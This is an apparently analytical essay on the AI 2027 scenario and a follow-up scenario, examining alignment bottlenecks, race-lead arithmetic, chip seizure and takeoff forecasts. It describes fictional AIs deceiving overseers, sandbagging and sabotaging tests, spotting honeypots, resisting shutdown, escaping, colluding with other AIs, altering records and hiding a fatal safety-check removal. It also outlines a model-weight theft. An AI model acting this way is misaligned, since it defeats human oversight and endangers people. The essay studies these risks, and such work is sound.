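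Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. In July 2028 DeepCent's misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space, and Safer-4 reports the conversation to the White House. The two systems design a treaty, and both countries start replacing their AI chips with new ones that can run only AI systems bound by the treaty. War becomes much less likely. By 2029 robots are common and many diseases are curable, and although inequality is extreme, everyone has enough to live on. Around 2030 the AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup. Countries then join a world government called the United Nations, which is obviously under American control.

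A small group of people, the Oversight Committee, remains in control of the AI systems. It now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve changes to the Spec. All members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI systems, which makes it harder for one member to plot against the rest.

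*AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee eventually shares its power with Congress and the public or keeps it for good. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the two endings, describe the alternative to extinction as an irreversible concentration of power. OpenBrain's alignment research produced a system that follows the Spec but could not determine who should have the right to change the Spec.

### Copies, computing power and people to check the work

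Diverted research labour could mean that OpenBrain assigns too few AI copies to alignment, gives it too little computing power, or has too few people who can check the results. A close rival might contribute to any of these shortages, but they need different remedies.

OpenBrain has plenty of AI copies. Assigning more copies of Agent-4 to alignment would give Agent-4 more time to work on making Agent-5 loyal to it. More copies of Agent-3 would be less dangerous, but OpenBrain cannot trust them to tell methods that work from ones that only seem to. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly blame the crisis on OpenBrain relying too heavily on Agent-3's research.

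Computing power is a more serious constraint, because a chip running a capabilities experiment cannot also run an alignment experiment. An appendix to *AI 2027* lists changes that OpenBrain might make when training Safer-2. One is to raise the share of compute used for alignment training, for example from 1% to 40%.

In November 2027 OpenBrain also takes over most of the computing power of its American competitors, which leaves it with 2.5 times as much as before. Suppose the percentages apply to all of its computing power, and call the original amount 100 units. Alignment training rises from 1 unit to 100 (40% of 250), and the amount left for everything else rises from 99 units to 150. Without the extra chips, the same change would be a large diversion from capabilities, leaving 60 units for everything else instead of 99.

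Extra computing power helps only if OpenBrain knows what to train for. An alignment budget of any size could have taught Agent-4 to look honest. OpenBrain finds a better training method for Safer-2 after people read the reasoning of many failed models and see what went wrong.

OpenBrain's main constraint is a shortage of people who can check the work. The alignment team in the race ending can use Agent-3 to code experiments rapidly, but Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the team as "bottlenecked on human judgment". As early as April 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in a day.

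If one person needs three days to check one day's work by one copy, ten people can keep up with about three copies. If OpenBrain assigned 1% of its 250,000 copies to alignment, the ten people could check about 1/750 of the work done by those 2,500 copies. Doubling the number of copies would double the amount of research, but the ten people could still check only about three copies' work.

More generally, let *A* be the number of alignment results that AI systems produce in a month, *H* the number of people checking them, and *k* the number of results that each person can check in a month. The number of results that OpenBrain has produced and checked is

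min(*A*, *H* × *k*)

or whichever of the two quantities is smaller. When *A* is much larger than *H* × *k*, more AI labour makes no difference. OpenBrain needs more people, or an easier way for each of them to check.

Before the vote, OpenBrain tries several ways to make checks easier. Agent-2 monitors Agent-3 and reports suspicious behaviour to people. OpenBrain also asks Agent-3 a question, erases its memory and asks again in different words, and a person investigates any differences between the answers. It sets up honeypots too, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, such as a message that the employee who monitors the system is away. These methods save human time but become less reliable as the systems improve. Agent-3 can guess that honeypots might be in use, and Agent-4 recognises its tests because they are shorter and simpler than its normal work.

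The slowdown ending raises both *H* and *k*. OpenBrain expands its alignment team from about ten researchers to about fifty and then to hundreds, and Safer-1's readable reasoning lets each researcher check more. The readable reasoning probably matters more at first than the added researchers, because at three days per check, fifty people could keep up with only 17 copies.

OpenBrain's new alignment strategy divides the work in the same way. AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the coding, work that would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. People read the reports, argue about them and decide whether to continue, because they do not fully trust the AI systems.

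An AI system that people could trust would remove most of the need for human checkers. OpenBrain hopes to use Safer-2 to check Safer-3, since Safer-2 can understand Safer-3's reasoning when people can't. But someone first has to establish that Safer-2 is trustworthy, because a mistake about that could pass to every later system.

Competition can worsen the shortage of human checking by reducing the time available. If the work divides up easily, ten people can do as much checking in ten months as fifty can in two. But a developer with a rival two months behind may not have ten months for checking.

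But OpenBrain could have had more people without slowing down. The several dozen outside experts exist in both endings, and OpenBrain vets them quickly once it decides to use them. Secrecy helps to explain why it did not use them earlier. Competition from DeepCent explains only part of that secrecy, which was meant to prevent leaks to the public as well as to keep research away from China.

### DeepCent's quick fix

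DeepCent is the clearest case of a rival causing a developer to do less alignment work. In January 2028 of the slowdown ending, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is similarly misaligned. OpenBrain dealt with this problem by spending a few months rebuilding its AI to be easier to check, but DeepCent cannot slow down to do the same without falling further behind.

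It therefore wants an alignment method that is quick to apply and hardly affects performance, and it hopes its tests will detect any failure. Hundreds of experts in China and the West claim to have a suitable method, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether one is safe. A company can find at least one expert to support almost any proposal, especially if the expert devised it.

The Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking and orders DeepCent to use a method of this kind. DeepCent, which has even less expertise in aligning advanced AI than OpenBrain had in August 2027, picks one that everyone present thinks will work.

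By June 2028 Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2, the next model, is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights, but the Chinese leadership suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that Safer-4 designed. China has older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been running security in DeepCent's datacentres. The following month, DeepCent-2 offers to betray China.

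DeepCent fits the claim about competition better than OpenBrain does. The OpenBrain committee members who want to continue can say that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. DeepCent already suspects that its model is misaligned and knows that a slower remedy exists, but thinks it doesn't have time for it. If OpenBrain had been much further behind, DeepCent could have tried the slower remedy.

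This example is limited too, because the amount of alignment work lost is unknown. *AI 2027* gives no figures for how DeepCent divides its AI copies or computing power. DeepCent also has very few experts, and might have chosen a bad method even with another six months to decide.

OpenBrain also faces a close rival. In December 2027 its AI is only about as capable as DeepCent's, yet the company keeps working on the slower remedy because it has about five times as much computing power and can expect to pull ahead again. By April 2028 its lead is still small, and it refuses its own researchers' pleas for more time. Both developers put more work into alignment when they can delay without falling too far behind, which depends on their computing power as well as on how close the rival is.

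## Test the rivalry: how long a two-month lead over China lasts

DeepCent picks a quick fix because it has no time to spare. OpenBrain has a two-month lead when the committee votes, and whether that is enough for a slower fix depends on how fast each company is progressing. *AI 2027* gives both companies' progress multipliers for August 2027, before the vote, and the slowdown ending gives them again for February 2028.

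| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Position |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | OpenBrain two months ahead |
| October 2027 | 70 with Agent-4, 20 with Safer-1 | Not given | OpenBrain two months ahead at the vote |
| December 2027 | Not given | Not given | About level |
| February 2028 | 200 | 150 | OpenBrain slightly ahead |

DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June, which is consistent with a two-month lead. But nobody in August expects DeepCent to close the gap. It works at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power, and new American export restrictions make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink.

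### What two months are worth

Two months of research at a multiplier of 25 produce 2 × 25 = 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or about 4.2 years. DeepCent has to make up that amount to draw level. More generally, suppose OpenBrain has a lead of *L* months, which it built at a multiplier of *M*. If OpenBrain now works at a multiplier of *o* and DeepCent at a multiplier of *d*, DeepCent catches up after

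*L* × *M* / (*d* − *o*)

months, as long as *d* is larger than *o*.

OpenBrain's multiplier falls to 20 when it switches to Safer-1, which is still twice DeepCent's August figure. If DeepCent had stayed at 10, OpenBrain would have kept pulling ahead during the slowdown, by ten months of ordinary progress every month. The fear of losing the lead therefore depends on DeepCent more than doubling its speed within a few months. It might, since OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 between June and August. But AI 2027 gives no multiplier for DeepCent between August and February, so the speeds in the next table are assumptions.

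| DeepCent's assumed multiplier | Time to close a two-month lead | Time to close a six-month lead |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | Never | Never |
| 30 | 5 months | 15 months |
| 40 | 2.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 60 | 1.25 months | 3.75 months |

OpenBrain spends about three months, from October to January, getting from Agent-4 to an aligned system of similar ability. A two-month lead lasts that long if DeepCent runs at 30, but not if it runs at 40. A six-month lead lasts that long in every row.

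The table overstates both leads because it uses a multiplier of 25 for OpenBrain throughout. OpenBrain's multiplier was about 3 in February, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 35 months of ordinary progress for the two months before August, and about 60 months for the six months before August. The six-month lead is three times as long but contains less than twice as much progress, because the multiplier was lower in the earlier months. If DeepCent ran at a multiplier of 40, it would close the two-month lead in 1.75 months and the six-month lead in three.

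A long lead helps mainly because a pursuer further behind also progresses more slowly. If DeepCent had followed OpenBrain's path six months behind, in October it would have had OpenBrain's April abilities and a multiplier between 4 and 10. Its multiplier would not have passed 20 until about the middle of January 2028. Until then, OpenBrain would have kept extending its lead with Safer-1, and by January it has the aligned Safer-2. On the scenario's numbers, OpenBrain could have slowed down with little risk to a six-month lead.

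All this arithmetic treats the two companies' multipliers as comparable, but they may not be, because each is measured against the company's own human researchers. DeepCent has fewer chips for experiments, so its researchers would presumably achieve less, and a multiplier of 40 there would then mean less progress than the same multiplier at OpenBrain. The lead would then last longer than the table shows.

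### Why the lead is gone by December

The formula also leaves out the largest single loss. OpenBrain works more slowly after the vote, and it also stops using its best system. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that it builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's pretraining, the first and largest stage of that model's training, and removes the unreadable internal memory that made later models so capable. At the end of October, OpenBrain's best working system is worse than the one it had in September.

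By then the two-month lead represented more progress than it had in August. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 25 in August to 50 in September and 70 with the October version of Agent-4, so the lead amounted to roughly 98 months of ordinary progress, or about eight years. If OpenBrain had kept all of that lead and continued at a multiplier of 20, DeepCent would have had to average almost 70 to catch up by December. DeepCent had less to make up because OpenBrain gave up some of the lead when it stepped back.

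A company that is two months behind, and can repeat the leader's progress at the leader's original speed, needs two months to reach the leader's present position. OpenBrain makes no net progress for three months, since its best system in January is about as good as its best system in October. American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25%, so it needs 2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.7 months to catch up instead of two. That puts parity in the second half of December. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not present the date as the product of this calculation, but the result agrees with their story.

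If DeepCent follows the same path as OpenBrain, a complete standstill at OpenBrain shortens its lead by about the length of the standstill, whatever the multipliers are. To know whether it could slow down without losing the lead, a committee would need to compare the length of the repair with the length of the lead. In AI 2027, the repair takes about a month longer than the lead lasts.

OpenBrain's researchers still know how Agent-4 worked, though, and Safer-3 uses a similar advanced design. A company that gives up a system does not have to rediscover everything that went into it, so it can recover faster than it advanced the first time. DeepCent has no equivalent knowledge to draw on once it reaches the frontier.

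### How OpenBrain gets back in front

In November the president negotiates with the leaders of the other American AI companies. They agree to support what AI 2027 calls "a form of soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including places in the merged project. The government then uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

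OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while China has about 10%. This increases OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent from 2:1 to 5:1. The United States as a whole has about 70%, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think OpenBrain would not get the other 20% because it is too scattered, too hard to secure or too important for other uses.

Experiments limit how fast an automated research company can go, and more chips allow more of them. The size of OpenBrain's speedup is uncertain. If research speed rose with the square root of computing power, for example, 2.5 times as many chips would make research about 1.6 times as fast, raising Safer-1's multiplier from 20 to about 32. If DeepCent's multiplier were 40, it would then need about six months to close a gap of 50 months of ordinary progress, compared with 2.5 months before. With a multiplier of 30, it would not close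 the gap.

The extra computing power matters more than it would have in 2025. Brilliant researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, and AI 2027 gives the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model as an example. By December AI systems are doing all the research in both countries, so human talent can no longer make up for the other side having five times as many chips.

OpenBrain's advantage in February is nevertheless smaller than one would expect from the ratio of chips. Its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, a ratio of four to three. In August, when OpenBrain had only twice as much computing power as DeepCent, the ratio was five to two. One explanation is that OpenBrain also had much better AI in August. Another is that the multipliers don't show all of its advantage in chips, because each one compares a company with its own unaided researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the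 February figures "highly uncertain estimates".

At those speeds OpenBrain gains 50 months of ordinary progress on DeepCent each month. DeepCent makes 150 months of progress in a month, so it could make up those 50 months in about ten days. Two months of racing, from February to April, would give OpenBrain a lead of about 20 days. This helps to explain why OpenBrain refuses to give its researchers more time in April, even though it has far more chips than DeepCent.

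The refusal is harder to justify if DeepCent's multiplier of 150 leaves out the effect of cyberattacks. In February, these attacks and the need to defend against them are slowing China's progress by 40%, and AI 2027 does not make clear whether the multiplier already allows for this. If it does not, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90, and OpenBrain's lead grows by 110 months of ordinary progress each month. By April OpenBrain would be about 2.4 months ahead, slightly more than at the vote, and could have given its alignment team several more weeks to check Safer-4.

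Such large totals also cannot keep growing forever, because research methods run into diminishing returns. AI 2027 gives the example of a line of progress that human researchers would exhaust in five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI systems would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. A leader that reaches such a limit has to wait for a new idea, and the company behind can catch up even if its research is no faster.

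Taking over the American companies protects OpenBrain against being overtaken, but it also gives China a reason to attack before the American advantage grows. Once OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, the Chinese leadership fears that America will build a lead nobody can overcome. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that.

### The theft that makes the race close

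DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and two months behind a year later. Much of the difference comes from a single theft of OpenBrain's model weights. Chinese intelligence officers believe they can steal the weights perhaps once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They consider taking Agent-1, which would speed up their research by nearly 50%, but wait for Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's research speed.

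Kokotajlo and Lifland describe how the theft might work. The attackers use an insider's credentials to take control of a set of servers running Agent-2, then extract the encryption keys that protect the model. During a routine update, about 25 servers each leak about 4% of the weights. The pieces are small enough to leave the datacentre within minutes without causing a large jump in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the network detects something odd, but the weights have already been stolen by the time company leaders have told the White House.

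OpenBrain's security in 2026 is good enough to resist criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a determined government. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that Chinese intelligence would already have had access to such a company for years. A theft is therefore believable, but the timing also has to be right. Stealing Agent-1 would have given DeepCent much less than stealing Agent-2. After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain closes most of its datacentres' fast outside connections, and stealing the much larger Agent-3 the same way would take over three months. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late.

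After the theft, DeepCent also has to learn to use the model. China has many different kinds of chips, which makes them harder to connect and program. Agent-2 can't make up for a shortage of chips, but it is good at the engineering that mixed hardware requires. Within about a month, DeepCent keeps its chips running and in use at a rate only slightly below that of American companies.

Judging by the arithmetic, OpenBrain could have slowed down and stayed ahead if the theft had failed. The argument that rivalry leaves no time for alignment therefore depends heavily on the February theft, which better security might have prevented. Spending money on protecting the weights would have given OpenBrain time for alignment research in October, although its security team was mostly unable to introduce measures that slowed research down.

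### A Chinese government that decides to race

DeepCent also needs its government's help. In AI 2027, China's leader is slow to give it because he prefers manufacturing to software and distrusts software companies. He commits to an all-out effort only when officials warn him that he can no longer ignore the race.

This decision matters because China starts with few chips. When China begins merging its AI research, the DeepCent group has nearly half of the country's AI computing power, and over 80% of new chips go to its new site at Tianwan. By August 2027 the site holds 60% of China's AI computing power, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere for less sensitive work. If DeepCent had only half of China's computing power in 2027, it would have about 5% of the world's. OpenBrain would have had four times as much even before taking over any other company.

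Export controls affect the race too. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that China's stock of AI chips doubles in the year to mid-2026, from the equivalent of 1.5 million to 3 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They attribute 800,000 of the increase to domestic production by Huawei, 450,000 (30%) to smuggling and 250,000 to legal imports. Stopping the smuggling would slow DeepCent without slowing OpenBrain, and would not require China's agreement or an attack on a datacentre.

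The Chinese government wants an arms control treaty in August and a mutual slowdown in December, partly because it is behind. It does not race out of a belief that racing is safe. AI 2027 only has to assume that China will keep racing if America does. This is a weaker assumption than that China is determined to win no matter what, and it leaves the leading country more room to slow down if it can show that it has.

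Outsiders would have trouble telling how close the race was. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare their six-month gap with the one between OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, a competitive model released in January 2025. They think the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and presumably had something of similar ability well before the release.

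Comparisons of published models measure how soon one company releases a product as good as another's, but the committee needs to know how far apart the unreleased systems are. These gaps can be very different in AI 2027, since OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January and does not release a version of Agent-3 until July. DeepCent's stolen copy of Agent-2 would not appear in a comparison of products either. If releases are two months apart, the actual lead could therefore be six months or zero, and intelligence about the rival's internal work would help the committee more than any public ranking.

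### Taking the chips without a legal fight

In the slowdown ending, the other American companies give up their computing power remarkably easily. Their chief executives file no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under new leadership. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted.

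If OpenBrain runs at a multiplier of 20 and DeepCent at 40, OpenBrain's lead lasts two and a half months. A court order that delayed the transfer of datacentres by three months would outlast that lead. Even with cooperation, engineers would have to connect and secure datacentres that belonged to five different companies, yet in the story OpenBrain is back in front about three months after the deal.

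The US government has already threatened to use this law on an AI company. ExoBrain (2026), a weekly newsletter, reported in February that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models. The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to compel it under the Defense Production Act if it refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a public letter. The threat in AI 2027 is therefore realistic, but the quiet reaction to it is less realistic.

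Officials can also get their way by asking. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. The officials seemed to worry that the wrong people could use the model to hack, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government.

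Both cases concern how one company's model may be used. The deal in AI 2027 would end five companies' most important projects and give their chips to a competitor, so their owners would have far more reason to go to court. But the government offers their chief executives a share of control over the most powerful technology ever built, which is more than it offered Anthropic. The executives are also less confident than OpenBrain that OpenBrain's work is safe, and joining gives them some say over it.

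This deal is easier to arrange because the scenario assumes that one American company is clearly in front. By July the trailing companies have systems close to what OpenBrain had in January. They have started asking for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, and have little chance of winning by themselves. A company only a month behind would have much more to lose by giving up.

### Three American companies instead of one

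AI Futures Project changed this premise in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* because a few American companies seemed to be competing for first place at the beginning of 2026. The scenario adds two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind OpenBrain going into 2027. DeepCent is over six months behind until it steals Agent-2. The scenario otherwise keeps the dates of AI 2027 to limit the number of changes, but it also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. The other major change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

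All three companies put capabilities first, because any that slows down will lose to the other two. OpenBrain and then NeuroMorph let their systems reason in a form people cannot read. Elaris finds that this makes bad behaviour harder to catch. It values its reputation for reliability, so at first it keeps its system's reasoning readable and accepts slower progress.

Competition also encourages the companies to release products early. In mid-2027 a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die of overdoses. Neuro-2's records show that it had identified the danger and did not tell the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the product and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. Elaris devotes 7% to safety, and OpenBrain, the leader, only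 3%.

These companies all have close rivals, yet one devotes three times as large a share to safety as another. A fatal accident and a commercial reputation influence that share as much as the distance to the next competitor does. NeuroMorph trains a new model, Neuro-3, and cannot rule out that the model has merely become better at hiding its faults. It deploys Neuro-3 inside the company anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. Elaris, which is also falling behind, gives up readable reasoning and uses NeuroMorph's research to train Elara-3, which does not show the misbehaviour Elaris found in its earlier experiments. As in AI 2027, the writers chose the safety percentages, so the figures illustrate how companies might respond to pressure but are not evidence of how real companies do.

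OpenBrain develops Agent-4 in September, and evidence grows that it is misaligned. Agent-4 expects to be shut down and prepares an escape. Because it helps run OpenBrain's security, it can let the next Chinese theft attempt succeed. At DeepCent, Agent-4 makes a pact with the Chinese model, Deep-1, which is also misaligned, and OpenBrain notices neither the escape nor the pact.

A whistleblower then leaks the memo about Agent-4, as in AI 2027, and the two smaller companies merge under the name Elaris. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's best system, Elara-3, to test each other. Over a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its makers, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous and conclude only that Agent-4 is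 more likely than not to be misaligned.

This persuades the White House to order OpenBrain to stop every copy of Agent-4. Elaris is allowed to keep running Elara-3 under strict controls. In November the government uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris. It has to choose which company should survive, and it picks the one with the more trustworthy system over the former leader. Elaris then devotes 20% of its computing power to alignment and control.

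By this time the United States has fallen behind China, less because of the slowdown than because Agent-4 had already taught Deep-1 much of what it knew. Agent-4 also copies itself to datacentres around the world and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries begin to use it, some because they fear American domination more than they fear Agent-4.

In December an Iranian drone swarm strikes an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America continues. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally have prepared biological weapons, but judge their chances of a successful takeover too low. They offer Elara-3 a deal, and it reports the conversation to the White House. Under the deal, the Chinese system will receive half of space's resources, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of America and its allies.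 The world switches off about 90% of its AI computing power for several months to enforce a public treaty, which conceals this bargain from most governments. People survive and eventually settle other planets, but they have given up three quarters of the resources they could have reached.

Close American rivals make it harder for a single company to slow down. At a research multiplier of 25, a one-month lead is worth only 25 months of ordinary progress. If OpenBrain slowed to a multiplier of 20 while a rival ran at 40, the rival would catch up in about five weeks. OpenBrain would also have to worry about rivals that can hire its staff and keep up without spies.

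Shutting down Agent-4 becomes easier for the government. In AI 2027, doing so leaves the country with old models and a new system less than a third as fast at research. In the later scenario, the president can shut Agent-4 down and still have another company's system, Elara-3, which is only slightly behind. Elara-3 can also be used to examine Agent-4 independently, so OpenBrain's critics do not have to rely on Agent-3. These benefits depend on Elaris having built a safer system than OpenBrain did. People can't read Elara-3's reasoning any better than Agent-4's, so its advantage is that its training went better. If that training had failed as OpenBrain's did, the government would have had two misaligned systems and no good substitute.

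It also depends on the companies still being separate when the alarm comes. In AI 2027, the US government closes five American projects to protect the lead over China. If it had closed them in August, as its contingency plan allowed, it would have had no alternative to Agent-4 when it needed one two months later.

Agent-4's escape shows that continuing can put the lead at risk too, because Agent-4 can hand itself to DeepCent for as long as it is in charge of OpenBrain's security. The executives in AI 2027 treat slowing down as the risk to the lead and continuing as the way to protect it. The White House decides to shut Agent-4 down in late October, several weeks after the theft.

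## Test the speed: whether the case depends on a fast takeoff

A two-month lead over DeepCent matters because OpenBrain can make so much progress in two months. In the race ending, its AI takes nine months to go from outperforming human coders to outperforming people at every intellectual task. At a fifth of that speed, the same change would take almost four years, and a company that stopped for three months to repair its AI would lose much less progress. The speed of the takeoff may therefore contribute as much to the disaster as the Chinese rival does.

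### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027. It codes as well as the best human in AI research, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. In August OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all the intellectual work in AI research. In November it has a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better at that work than any human, and in December it has superintelligence.

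In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long each step would take human researchers without AI help and with a fixed amount of computing power for training. They then shortened that time using the progress multiplier they expected from the AI available at each milestone.

The multiplier keeps rising between milestones. If it grows by a constant percentage with each year's worth of human progress, from *a* at one milestone to *b* at the next, work that would take people *H* years takes

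*H* × (1 − *a*/*b*) / (*a* × ln(*b*/*a*))

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The fourth column below applies this formula to Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimates. It is a simplification of their simulation, but it gives similar results to the story.

| Step | Time for humans alone | Multiplier | Time with AI help | Time in the race ending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 5 months |
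| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 1 month |

The three steps compress 118 years of human research into about ten months. The last two steps account for all but four of those years, and their estimates are the least certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for how long the middle step would take humans alone is 2.3 to 380 years. At 380 years, that step would take about six years with AI help instead of under four months.

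The forecast accompanying AI 2027 gave a median date for superintelligence of April 2028, four months later than in the story, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. The forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgement, according to a note added in December 2025. AI 2027 itself says that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland already allow for some bottlenecks in their estimates. They guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get. If coding took half of researchers' time, doing it instantly would only double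 their pace.

Amdahl's law matters less once AI can do every part of the job. In an exchange in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one participant was startled to learn that the definition of a superhuman AI researcher requires it to beat people at basically everything except vision. This breadth makes the milestone harder to reach, but once it is reached, no human step remains to slow research.

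Experiments would still need chips. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario's answer is that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips, and that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. But researchers made those improvements while their supply of chips was also growing quickly, so this progress does not show how fast algorithms could improve if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and the number of chips hardly changed.

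### Errors in the timelines model

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses a separate model to estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive. Lifland told Filan that two critics, Peter Johnson and a writer known as titotal, had found real problems with that model.

Titotal, a computational physicist, concentrated on how the model extended the trend in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In one version of the model, the horizon takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings then fits into

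4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. The forecasters gave this curve about a 40% probability, and the original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

They gave a similar probability to an "exponential" curve, but this also accelerated, because the model separately added the help that AI gives to AI research. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than the 3–30% one of the forecasters believed. Titotal also fitted a simpler curve to the same data, which matched about as well but gave a horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one.

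The forecasters preferred a second method, which began with the date when AI would reach top scores on a benchmark of research engineering. They published a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it. It used the forecasters' own estimates of the date, which Lifland said the curve had informed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged several mistakes and awarded titotal $500. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. At first they thought the criticism would not change their median date much, but later said it might. They also replaced a graph on the scenario's website that did not show a real run of the model.

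Lifland described another error to Filan. The model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, progress would go twice as fast. But each new discovery takes more work as researchers use up the easier ones, so some of the extra productivity only keeps progress from slowing down. The team's rebuilt model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original did. Much of the change came from smaller projected gains from AI before that point.

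These corrections affect when the takeoff starts more than how fast it goes. The takeoff forecast separately estimates how long humans alone would need for each step, so it can allow for discoveries getting harder. A superhuman coder that arrived in 2031 could still lead to superintelligence within a year.

The rebuilt model makes the speed of takeoff depend largely on two quantities. One, *M*, measures how much better AI becomes at choosing and interpreting experiments as its software improves. The other, β, measures how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. Each tenfold improvement in software efficiency multiplies the rate of useful research by 10 to the power *M*, and the next tenfold improvement requires total research to grow by a factor of 10 to the power β. In the simplest version, with computing power fixed, each tenfold improvement takes

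10^(β − *M*)

times as long as the one before.

Suppose β is 1. If *M* is 1.2, each tenfold improvement takes 37% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it reaches some other limit. If *M* is 0.8, each takes 58% longer, and AI research slows down unless companies add more chips. A modest difference in *M* can decide whether there is a fast takeoff at all, and Lifland says researchers have barely studied it in public.

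### How the forecasts have moved

Since December 2025 the team has mostly moved its dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI system that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. This is a lower bar than a superhuman coder.

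In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the figure to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculated that at that pace an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become 12 months. But the grade covers events only up to mid-2026, before the takeoff was due to begin. AI progress could match every prediction for 2026 and then slow in 2027 because of a shortage of chips for experiments, or move faster than the scenario.

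Lifland forecasts a slower takeoff than the one in the story. He told Filan that his median estimate of the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a 20% chance of more than about ten. In August the team changed its model to include the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from improved software. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland then both adjusted their own forecasts towards a faster takeoff than the model's. One of Lifland's reasons was that AI would also help to design and build chips.

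Expectations moved again in November 2026, when Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi thought the team had gone slightly too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, though not much less, and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

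### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

A new report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, prompted many of these revisions. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and they concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests.

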